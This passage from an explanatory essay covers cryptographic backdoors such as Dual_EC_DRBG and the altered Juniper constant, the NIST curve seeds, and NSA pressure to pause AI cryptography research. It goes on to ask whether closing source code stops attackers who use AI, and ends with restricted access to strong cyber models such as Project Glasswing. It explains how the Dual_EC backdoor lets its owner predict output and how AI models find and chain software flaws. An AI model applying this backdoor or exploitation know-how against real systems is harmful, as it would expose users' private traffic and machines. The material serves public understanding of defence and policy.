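Whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = d · Q. An eavesdropper who knows d can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, recover the point s(new) · Q, and multiply it by d to get s(new) · P. The first coordinate of that point is the generator's next secret, so the eavesdropper can then predict all later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. The standard did not explain where Q had come from, and products that needed government certification had to use the published points.

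In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST quickly advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it from its recommendations the next year. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the generator its default under a $10 million contract with the NSA, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody outside the agency has produced the number d, but the mathematician John Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the backdoor as established, as do most cryptographers.

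Outsiders can take over a backdoor of this kind, even though it is designed so that only its owner can use it. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the same generator in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper's code and replaced its Q, a single number, with another. If they knew the d that matched the new Q, as they very likely did, they could decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private, without needing the NSA's secret. Juniper did not discover the change until 2015.

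### A timestamp from August 1997

The exposure of Dual_EC_DRBG also cast doubt on numbers the NSA had supplied for several elliptic curves. NIST published these curves in 2000 for digital signatures and other uses, and they now help secure much of the web. Each curve is derived by running a number called a seed through a hash function. The hash prevents the designer from choosing a curve directly, but a designer who knew of a secret weakness in one curve in a trillion could have tried about a trillion seeds to find a weak curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had generated them, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find the wording that produced the seeds.

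In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from a standard random number generator started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced them with a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from a clock time of 01:52:34 Universal Time on August 16, 1997.

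This leaves very little room for a backdoor. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves generated from it, it would have had only about a billion options. A technique that two cryptographers described in 2017 would have needed about a trillion times as many. A billion tries would be enough to find a much more common weakness, but outside researchers have studied these curves for more than 25 years and would probably have found it. Valsorda now recommends the curves over their main rival. A minor open question is why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds the process produced.

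The NSA could have prevented all this by writing down the generator and the time. Specialists mostly trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound systems, which is why he had offered a reward for the answer. Designers can easily avoid such doubts by taking their numbers from a source that leaves them no choice, such as the digits of pi, or by publishing a rule that only one number satisfies. The NSA's silence concealed an improvement in DES and a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, but it concealed nothing in the curves. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart at the time, so evidence of one backdoor gave them a reason to distrust everything else the agency had left unexplained.

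### The request to pause cryptography research

AI models can now find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Anthropic told HAWK's developers before it published. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is replacing its older public-key cryptography with post-quantum systems, designed to resist future quantum computers, and it is useful to find faults in the new systems before everyone depends on them.

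The state's response changed when unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, adds that Google also stopped in November and that Anthropic has held back since October. The NSA is considering further rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings.

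In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses and reported them to the government. They described no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They do not mention a pause, and they cite the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

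Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes that argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports coordination with the security agencies and thinks researchers should hold back a dangerous discovery while people repair the systems it affects. But she distinguishes delaying publication from delaying discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, so if people stop trying, cryptographers stop gaining reasons to trust it. She also doubts that one country or a few companies can keep mathematics to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

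The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken the encryption in question but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials fear that China would steal the work. China can't steal work that nobody has done, and a pause would also give owners of vulnerable systems time to replace them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when.

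How much time a pause gains depends on how far behind the rivals are. The security specialist Christopher Soghoian says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and a source in Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that held for cryptography, Chinese researchers could do in January what Anthropic could do in October. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography until the first half of 2027, and most organisations will take longer. A short delay is worth having during an emergency repair, but a long pause would leave American defenders knowing less than their adversaries.

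Another problem with the proposed first look is that the NSA could use a new weakness before warning anybody. For about five years it exploited a serious flaw in Windows without telling Microsoft. Then somebody stole and published the agency's tool, and in May 2017 the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, after the NSA finally warned it, but many machines had not installed it. The agency has behaved better this time. It issued a public warning on December 2, sooner than the companies expected, and urged users to move to post-quantum cryptography. A binding deadline for disclosure would make such warnings depend less on the agency's judgement in each case.

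### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases are a strong argument against giving a state a secret that opens everyone's systems, but a weaker one against using state expertise. The NSA improved DES and gave a useful warning in December 2026. People can benefit from such help without handing over any keys, if outsiders can check it.

Clipper is a poor guide to whether controls on AI would fail. Its opponents could easily refuse it in 1993 because they could use PGP, which one programmer had written and anyone could copy. A leading AI model needs enormous computing power, and only a few companies can build one. If the Reuters account is right, the NSA stopped work at three of them without a new law. A researcher who disagrees with the pause has few other places to do the same work. Foreign laboratories and open-weight models may eventually provide an alternative, though probably not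 as quickly as PGP did.

The measures also differ in whom they put at risk. Clipper would have weakened its users' security, whereas a limit on using AI to break encryption leaves everyone's encryption as it was and protects people who have no say in what the AI companies do. The argument about stored keys therefore applies more to the companies' findings and model weights, which somebody could steal, than to the limit itself. State-held keys to governed AI chips would be closer to Clipper.

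Outsiders would find it harder to correct a bad decision about AI than a bad cryptographic standard. Shumow and Ferguson could identify the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG because the standard was public, and Valsorda could confirm the origin of the elliptic curve seeds with a short program. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that it is unclear why officials keep this quiet. Outsiders cannot rerun those tests without the models. Clearing the elliptic curves of suspicion took 26 years even though every seed was published, and later researchers would have much less to examine if both the decision and the model were secret.

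## Does closing source code keep out attackers who use AI?

Many software developers publish their source code (the program text that programmers write) and let anyone reuse it. Outsiders can then check the code, as they could check NIST's curves. In 2026 two prominent publishers of open code withdrew much of it because they feared attackers would use AI to search it for flaws.

### Two withdrawals

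Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, closed its main source code on April 14 after five years of keeping it public. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet wrote that breaking into an application used to take an expert a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI model scan public code systematically. Pumfleet's examples include a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in a security-focused operating system. Pumfleet added that each of the new AI scanners reports different flaws, so no single test can show that code is safe.

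Critics answered that defenders can use the same tools. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* points out that developers have since fixed the 27-year-old flaw, and that a leading Linux developer apparently uses AI to look for bugs in Linux. The article also questions whether AI was the reason for Cal.com's decision or an excuse. Strix (2026), an AI security company that had privately reported flaws in Cal.com's platform, believed Cal.com's concern was sincere.

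NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, followed two weeks later. In an internal note, it told staff to make all code repositories, the online folders that hold a program's code and its history, private by default from May 11. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), an Engineering Board had to approve exceptions. The note cited AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can draw inferences from large amounts of code and configuration detail. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary.

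HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* reports that researchers had found Mythos could expose "pretty severe" flaws in commonly used software. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) traces NHS England's decision to lock down its code to flaws reported through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defence. But NHS England had already removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, before Mythos appeared. It called the removal a routine clean-up. Digital Health News's *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* cites a source who said the reasons were security and a lack of capacity to maintain open code.

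Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS unit NHSX, objected on the blog shkspr.mobi that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, page designs and internal tools that could not realistically lead to a security incident. NHSX had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the public could download it. Eden says this caused no security incidents, though attackers then had nothing like today's AI. Saif Abed, a security consultant, thought NHS England's step was a sensible temporary measure, but expected it to be followed by a published threat assessment and a funded plan. OpenSSF found no published threat assessment by September.

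On May 14 the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the science department replied in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, without naming NHS England. They told departments to keep code open by default. A department that wants an exception should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publishing the code would add and a realistic path to harm, and should review the exception periodically. They accepted that published code can speed up an attacker's work, perhaps more so with AI, but judged this effect modest compared with that of slow repairs. They cited user research for this but gave no figures.

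NHS England did not change course in response to the guidance. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that about a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations disappeared from public view between May and November 23, including at least 152 since the start of September.

### Why openness might make no difference

Source code helps both attackers and defenders find bugs. In 2002 Ross Anderson showed that, under certain conditions, it helps them equally. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* gives the argument more fully.

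Suppose a program has many bugs that would let an intruder in. Testers find bug i at a rate of E(i) per hour, so the chance that it remains after t hours of testing is e^(−E(i)·t). The program's failure rate is then the sum of the rates of the bugs that are likely to remain:

E = Σ E(i) · e^(−E(i)·t)

By this time, testers have removed most of the bugs that turn up much more often than once in t hours. Bugs that turn up much less often add little to the sum. Most of the danger comes from bugs that turn up about once in t hours, and each of those adds at most 0.37/t. If the program has about as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000, and so on, the sum comes to

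E ≈ K/t,

where a lower K means better original code. Anderson uses an argument from statistical mechanics to explain why large, well-tested programs end up roughly in this state. If K is 1, an attacker who faces a program with 10,000 hours of testing behind it needs about 10,000 more to find a bug.

Now suppose the developer hides the source code from everyone, which makes each bug λ times harder to find. The attacker works λ times more slowly, but the testers have also done only t/λ hours' worth of useful work. The attacker's rate of success becomes

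E = (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t,

and λ cancels. With λ = 4, those 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many bugs as 2,500 hours with the source. Someone who could read the source would find the next bug in about 2,500 hours, but the attacker can't read it and needs four times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

The proof assumes that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Anderson expected real systems to depart from these assumptions and wanted to use the theorem to find which departures matter. In 2004, Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users to test it as Linux did, so the formula implied that it should be more reliable by the same factor. Yet both had about 50 reported flaws a year. Anderson suggested that Linux had better code or more effective testers, either of which can outweigh a large difference in the number of testers.

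### A million rare bugs

Defenders are in a much worse position if each bug is hard to find. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would need only about 1,000 hours to find one of them and get in. A defender who had already searched for a million hours would have only a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug.

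The defender's million hours of testing remove about 1,000 bugs but leave 999,000, so the attacker's expected search grows only from 1,000 hours to 1,001. Even a billion hours of testing would lengthen it to only about 2,700. Hiding the code would help more if it slowed only the attacker. With λ = 4, the expected search would be 4,000 hours. Removing whole classes of bugs would help far more still, for example by using programming tools that make a common kind of memory error impossible.

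AI undermines one assumption behind the 0.1%. If the attacker and the defender use the same model, they will probably tend to find the same bugs first, so a defender who runs the model before releasing the program can remove many of the bugs the attacker would have found. This works less well if the attacker has a different model. Pumfleet observed that scanners disagree, which suggests that a second model may find bugs the first one missed. Similarly, Anderson noted that when a program seems reliable after one person tests it, somebody else often finds several bugs quickly.

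### Can a company test its own hidden code?

Cal.com can still scan its code after hiding it from attackers, so closing the code slows outsiders but not its own testers. The attacker's success rate then falls to K/(λt). In the earlier example, the attacker would need 40,000 hours instead of 10,000.

Anderson argued in 2002 that outside testers would soon do far more testing than the company's own. Suppose 50 employees each test a program for 1,000 hours with the source, and then 30,000 customers each test it for 1,000 hours without. Even if an hour with the source is worth 100 hours without it (λ = 100), the customers' testing is equivalent to 300,000 hours with the source, six times the employees' total. Most of the testing has then been done without the source, just as the attack is, so the employees' access to it makes the attacker's job only about a sixth harder.

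That answer assumed that testing needs people, whereas a company can now buy it as computing time. Let a be the hours of testing that a company does with the source. Let b(open) be the hours that outsiders contribute if the code is public, and b(closed) the hours they contribute if it is hidden. The attacker then needs (a + b(open))/K hours if the code is open and (λ·a + b(closed))/K if it is closed. Closing therefore makes the attacker's search longer if

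(λ − 1) · a > b(open) − b(closed).

The company's own testing, multiplied by λ − 1, has to exceed the outside help it loses. In the table, K = 1 and outsiders are assumed to stop testing when the code closes.

| Case | Company's own testing (hours) | Outside testing if open (hours) | Attacker's search if open (hours) | If closed, λ = 4 (hours) | If closed, λ = 1.2 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
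| Popular project with little money | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Rich company with a popular product | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 400,000 | 120,000 |
| Small company that few outsiders examine | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1,200 |

AI has probably increased both kinds of testing. Metabase (2026), which publishes an open-source tool for analysing data, thinks open code has lost most of its old advantage, because any company can now pay for the same scan that outside researchers used to do for credit or rewards. But Linux is getting more outside help. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its lead developers, said AI-written security reports were mostly worthless until about March, when they became good and real (quoted in Willison, 2026). Outsiders could still easily outspend any one company on testing a system as widely used as Linux, but probably not on testing a scheduling application.

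The best scanning may also be expensive. In a discussion published as apenwarr.ca's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), the chief executive of Tailscale, a network security company, predicted that the strongest models would become extremely expensive to use and that small projects would never be able to afford them. Pumfleet, who took part in the discussion, had no access to Mythos and felt unable to defend Cal.com against it. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a cheaper option, a free framework that its security team has used to report more than 80 flaws, though the AI model that runs it still costs money.

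Closing source code therefore suits rich companies best. A thousand firms that rely on the same open library can all benefit from one thorough scan, although Varian's model predicts that most will wait for someone else to pay for it. If each firm used its own closed program instead, each would have to buy its own scan. A small company that closes its code may lose its free testers without being able to replace them.

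### How much does missing source code slow an attacker?

Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* reports that Cal.com cited a security vendor's claim that open applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit. The vendor gave no method, but the two estimates are not far apart.

Software usually reaches its users compiled into machine instructions, without the names and comments that explain the code. Hiding the source helped in large part because reconstructing a program's logic from those instructions used to be slow work for specialists. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) describes an experiment with a 1986 Apple IIe program that survived as machine code printed in hexadecimal. An AI model reconstructed the logic, added labels and explanations, and found a subtle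 bug in which the program failed to check whether a search had succeeded.

Programs for the Apple IIe were tiny by modern standards, so the experiment shows that AI can work without source code but gives little evidence of how much computing it would need for a program with millions of instructions. The AISI test is better evidence about modern systems. Its network used Windows, whose source code is not public, and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in every time. But intruders can often get in through weak settings and stolen passwords, which don't require reading any code. A direct test would be to give one model a large program with and without its source code and compare how much computing it needed to find the same flaws.

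If λ falls from 4 to 1.2, the rich company in the table gains nothing by closing its code, and the other two are worse off. Compiled programs probably give AI models slightly less information than source code does, because a programmer's comments and names reveal what the code was supposed to do. But the advantage of closing code is likely to shrink as models improve, so a company that closes its code now should not count on the same protection in a few years.

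Anderson also describes a system whose obscurity protected it until people began looking for flaws. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had studied them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and Anderson judged that they had made the technology largely ineffective. AI could end this protection just as suddenly for many obscure programs at once, because it lets people search for flaws with little effort.

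### Online services and old copies

Closing source code protects an online service more than it protects software that people install. A service such as Cal.com runs on the company's own servers, so an attacker has no compiled copy of the server program to study. The attacker has to send requests and observe the replies, and the company can log, slow down or block those requests. With the source, the attacker could look for flaws offline without alerting anyone. The maker of a phone app or an operating system can't prevent offline searches by hiding the source, because every customer has a compiled copy.

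Attackers can still find many vulnerabilities in closed-source software by probing it as it runs. *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, a guest post by Ahmad on Cal.com's website, describes 90 days of autonomous AI tests against running systems and concludes that modern applications are continuously vulnerable. Ahmad's company sells such tests.

Cal.com had already rewritten major parts of its production system, including those that handle logins and customer data, so the old public version is an incomplete guide to the new one. Closing the source also hides which code is new, and experienced testers look for bugs in recently added code. Anderson considered being able to identify new code easily a real advantage of source access for attackers.

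NHS England gained much less, because others already had copies of its code. Eden helped to back up every repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish those copies. In late May a public catalogue of government code listed 1,287 repositories under *NHS England*, of which only 371 were active. If the other 71% were no longer changing, making them private hid almost nothing from a determined attacker. Code that is still changing would slowly become better protected. If a team rewrites a fifth of its program each year, about half of the program will be new after three years. GDS and the science department warned that such changes also make closure hard to reverse, because a team has to check more and more unpublished code before reopening the repository.

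### Why quick repairs may matter more

Suppose an attacker who can read the source needs m days on average to find a flaw in a new release, and the developer needs p days to find the flaw and install a fix. If attackers find flaws at random, the chance that the attacker gets there first is

1 − e^(−p/(λ·m)),

with λ = 1 for open code. The effects of hiding code and repairing it are interchangeable in this formula, because making the attacker four times slower does as much as making the repair four times faster. The following examples take m = 40.

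| Arrangement | Days to repair | Chance that the attacker is first |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 30 | 53% |
| Closed code, λ = 4 | 30 | 17% |
| Closed code, λ = 1.2 | 30 | 46% |
| Open code | 7.5 | 17% |
| Closed code, λ = 4 | 7.5 | 5% |

A company can do both, as the last row shows, but the benefit of quick repairs does not depend on λ staying high. Quick repairs also help with flaws in other people's software. If HSJ is right that the flaws that alarmed NHS England were in commonly used software, closing NHS England's own repositories could at most hide which of its systems relied on that software. Anyone who found the flaws elsewhere could still try to exploit them on NHS systems.

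Secrecy gives little protection once attackers can study a released fix. Anderson cites security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that, if bugs are numerous and independent, publishing fixes might do more harm than good. The fixed program would still have many other bugs, while unfixed copies would become trivial to attack. The danger depends on how long people take to install fixes, and some have good reason to delay, because an update can break a system they rely on. An online service has an advantage because one company can update the program for all its customers at once.

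Open code creates more work in the short term. Anderson noted that outside testers with access to the source would find more bugs early on, and the company's staff would have to fix them all. Metabase describes a similar burden in 2026 and understands why a commercial company would avoid it, though it expects open and closed programs to end up about equally secure. A company with few programmers may reasonably want a pause to clear its backlog. But GDS and the science department told departments not to keep code private as a substitute for maintaining it, and to repair or retire systems they can't maintain safely. If NHS England lacked the capacity to maintain its open code, closing the code would have hidden that problem without solving it.

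Secrecy can also reduce the pressure on vendors to fix flaws. Anderson's team gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Without a publication date, the vendor might have done nothing.

### Who gains control when code closes?

A vendor that closes its code gains control over its customers. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) lists being able to read and fix the code among the main benefits of open code. Customers who can do both can repair a flaw that the vendor ignores, hire somebody else to maintain the program, or check what it does with their data. Cal.com still offers an open version, Cal.diy, but recommends it only for personal use. Cal.diy lacks features that organisations need, such as team accounts and single sign-on (one login for all of a company's programs), and its documentation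 directs commercial users to the paid product. A firm that wants those features now has to pay Cal.com or move to another program.

Companies may also hide code from AI to protect themselves from competitors. Bleasel describes a February proposal by the drawing-software company tldraw to make its tests private, because a competitor could have an AI agent rebuild the product from them. The company's founder later called the proposal mostly a joke. A company with that worry could easily present its decision as a security measure, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. The clearest sign of a security motive would be closing only a narrow part of the code and setting a date for review, as the government guidance recommends for exceptions. Pumfleet hopes that Cal.com can return to open source one day but has set no date.

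The change gave NHS England more power over outside reviewers. Näder reports that the withdrawn repositories include code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Researchers who doubt a published figure can no longer check how the agency calculated it, and other public bodies can't reuse the code. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) adds that publishing code makes public bodies less dependent on particular vendors. NHS England's own teams also lost some control, because the Engineering Board now decides whether they may publish.

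Digital Health News quotes an advocate of open code who cites Horizon, the Post Office accounting system that Fujitsu built with closed code. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 people who ran local post offices. Their lawyers would have been more likely to find those errors if they had seen the code, though the Post Office also withheld what it knew about the faults. Courts could order a company to show its code to experts without publishing it, which would correct some injustices of this kind. But someone must first suspect the software enough to go to court, whereas anyone can examine open code.

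The government guidance has not stopped NHS England from closing its code, which OpenSSF attributes to weak enforcement and the agency's considerable independence. Eden's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026) suggests that GDS might need the power to veto such decisions, but warns against letting it become a bottleneck. A veto would concentrate decisions about publication in GDS, giving it authority over every department, but would let far more people outside government inspect the code.

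## Who loses when the strongest AI models are kept restricted?

Besides hiding source code from attackers' AI models, it is possible to keep the models themselves from attackers by restricting who can use them. Under staged access, a company with a model that could carry out attacks gives it to chosen defenders first, so they can fix flaws before anyone else has a comparable tool. The company then gradually admits more users as its safeguards improve. In the meantime, everyone without access has to use weaker tools.

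### Project Glasswing

In the best-known case, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7, 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation.

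Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, which is trivial for a bank but a lot for a volunteer.

Mythos Preview's early finds included a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) reported a total of over 129,000 flaws for April to July, including 33,000 high-risk ones.

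Outsiders cannot check most of those numbers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair flaws in their own products, and those repairs do not appear in any public count. Anthropic does publish figures for the flaws its models found in open-source software.

### Many findings, few repairs

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals up to November 2:

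| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's review a week later was much harsher. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's own *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure".

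That comparison is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The figure of 217 is also too low. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never answered its report, and notes that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data.

But even 629 is only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. In May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed 532 flaws, but the backlog of reported but unrepaired flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. They were clearing roughly 3% or 4% of the backlog each month, and at that pace about half of today's backlog would remain after a year and a half. The true rate may be somewhat better, since Anthropic probably misses some fixes, but a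 released fix protects nobody until people install it.

Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting a verdict. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic now sends many reports without that review to projects that ask for them. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

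VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. That rate, 0.45%, is about a third of the rate for all flaws. But Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them, and the low rate could also mean that this approach is working.

AI could also write the repairs, but it is worse at that. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the program's other behaviour unchanged, and they often blocked one route to a flaw but left others open. Newer models probably do better, and six difficult flaws are a small sample, but skilled people still have to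 check the patches. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Who was left outside

All eleven launch partners had their headquarters in the United States, but even some American defenders had to wait. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two weeks after the launch that CISA, the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access, although some other government agencies did. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

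Joining late is worth much less than joining early. Suppose it takes nine months for freely available models to match a restricted one. An organisation that joined Glasswing at the launch would have nine months to repair its systems, one that joined in June would have seven, and one that had to wait for Anthropic's wider programme in October would have three.

Foreign users also depended on the US government. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks risky security work. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* says that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and that Anthropic switched off both models for everybody to be sure of complying. Organisations defending critical infrastructure lost access too, according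 to Cyber Security News. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved, according to the announcements listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A water company in Brazil would instead have to consider whether to build its defences around a tool that a foreign government can withdraw overnight.

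To help volunteer projects, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch and announced $35 million in credits in August. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Volunteers who join get the results without needing access to the models.

The main problem for many of these projects was a shortage of people to read reports and write fixes, not a lack of access. Free scans gave their maintainers more to do. An account reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic saying that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was receiving so many.

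Small companies can also benefit from a restricted model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a suggested patch or an alert. This makes misuse harder, since the customer can't ask the model for an attack. It also helps established security vendors, because small companies get Mythos-level protection by buying from a vendor Anthropic has approved, while vendors without approval have to sell something weaker.

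### Who gets approval now

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the invitation list in October with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
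| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

An independent researcher can now get first-level access with a paid account, a government ID and perhaps a live selfie, which is a large change from April. The higher levels favour established firms. A small testing company with no accreditation or published discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews new applicants for the top level together with the US government, while existing Glasswing members move there automatically, so the organisations Anthropic chose in the spring keep their lead over later applicants.

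Most users must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides on the new application.

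OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 and, by contrast, let individuals apply from the start by verifying their identity. In April OpenAI began to offer approved users a model that refuses less security work, and planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams. It argued that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI still sets the conditions and can refuse applicants, but a small firm can pass an identity check much more easily than it can get an invitation. In June OpenAI also launched Project Daybreak to work with partners on patching. By October the two access schemes looked fairly similar.

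Wider vetting leaves out fewer defenders, but it gives attackers more accounts to steal or borrow. Anthropic therefore requires stronger security from users at higher levels, including background checks for the top two. Neither company can do much to stop an approved employee from misusing the model once, though both can close the account afterwards.

Outsiders could judge the vetting better if the companies published how many applicants they refused, from which countries and why. Anthropic already does something similar for flaws. It lists a hash of each finding in a ledger before revealing the details, so people can later confirm that it didn't alter the record.

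### The case for holding a model back

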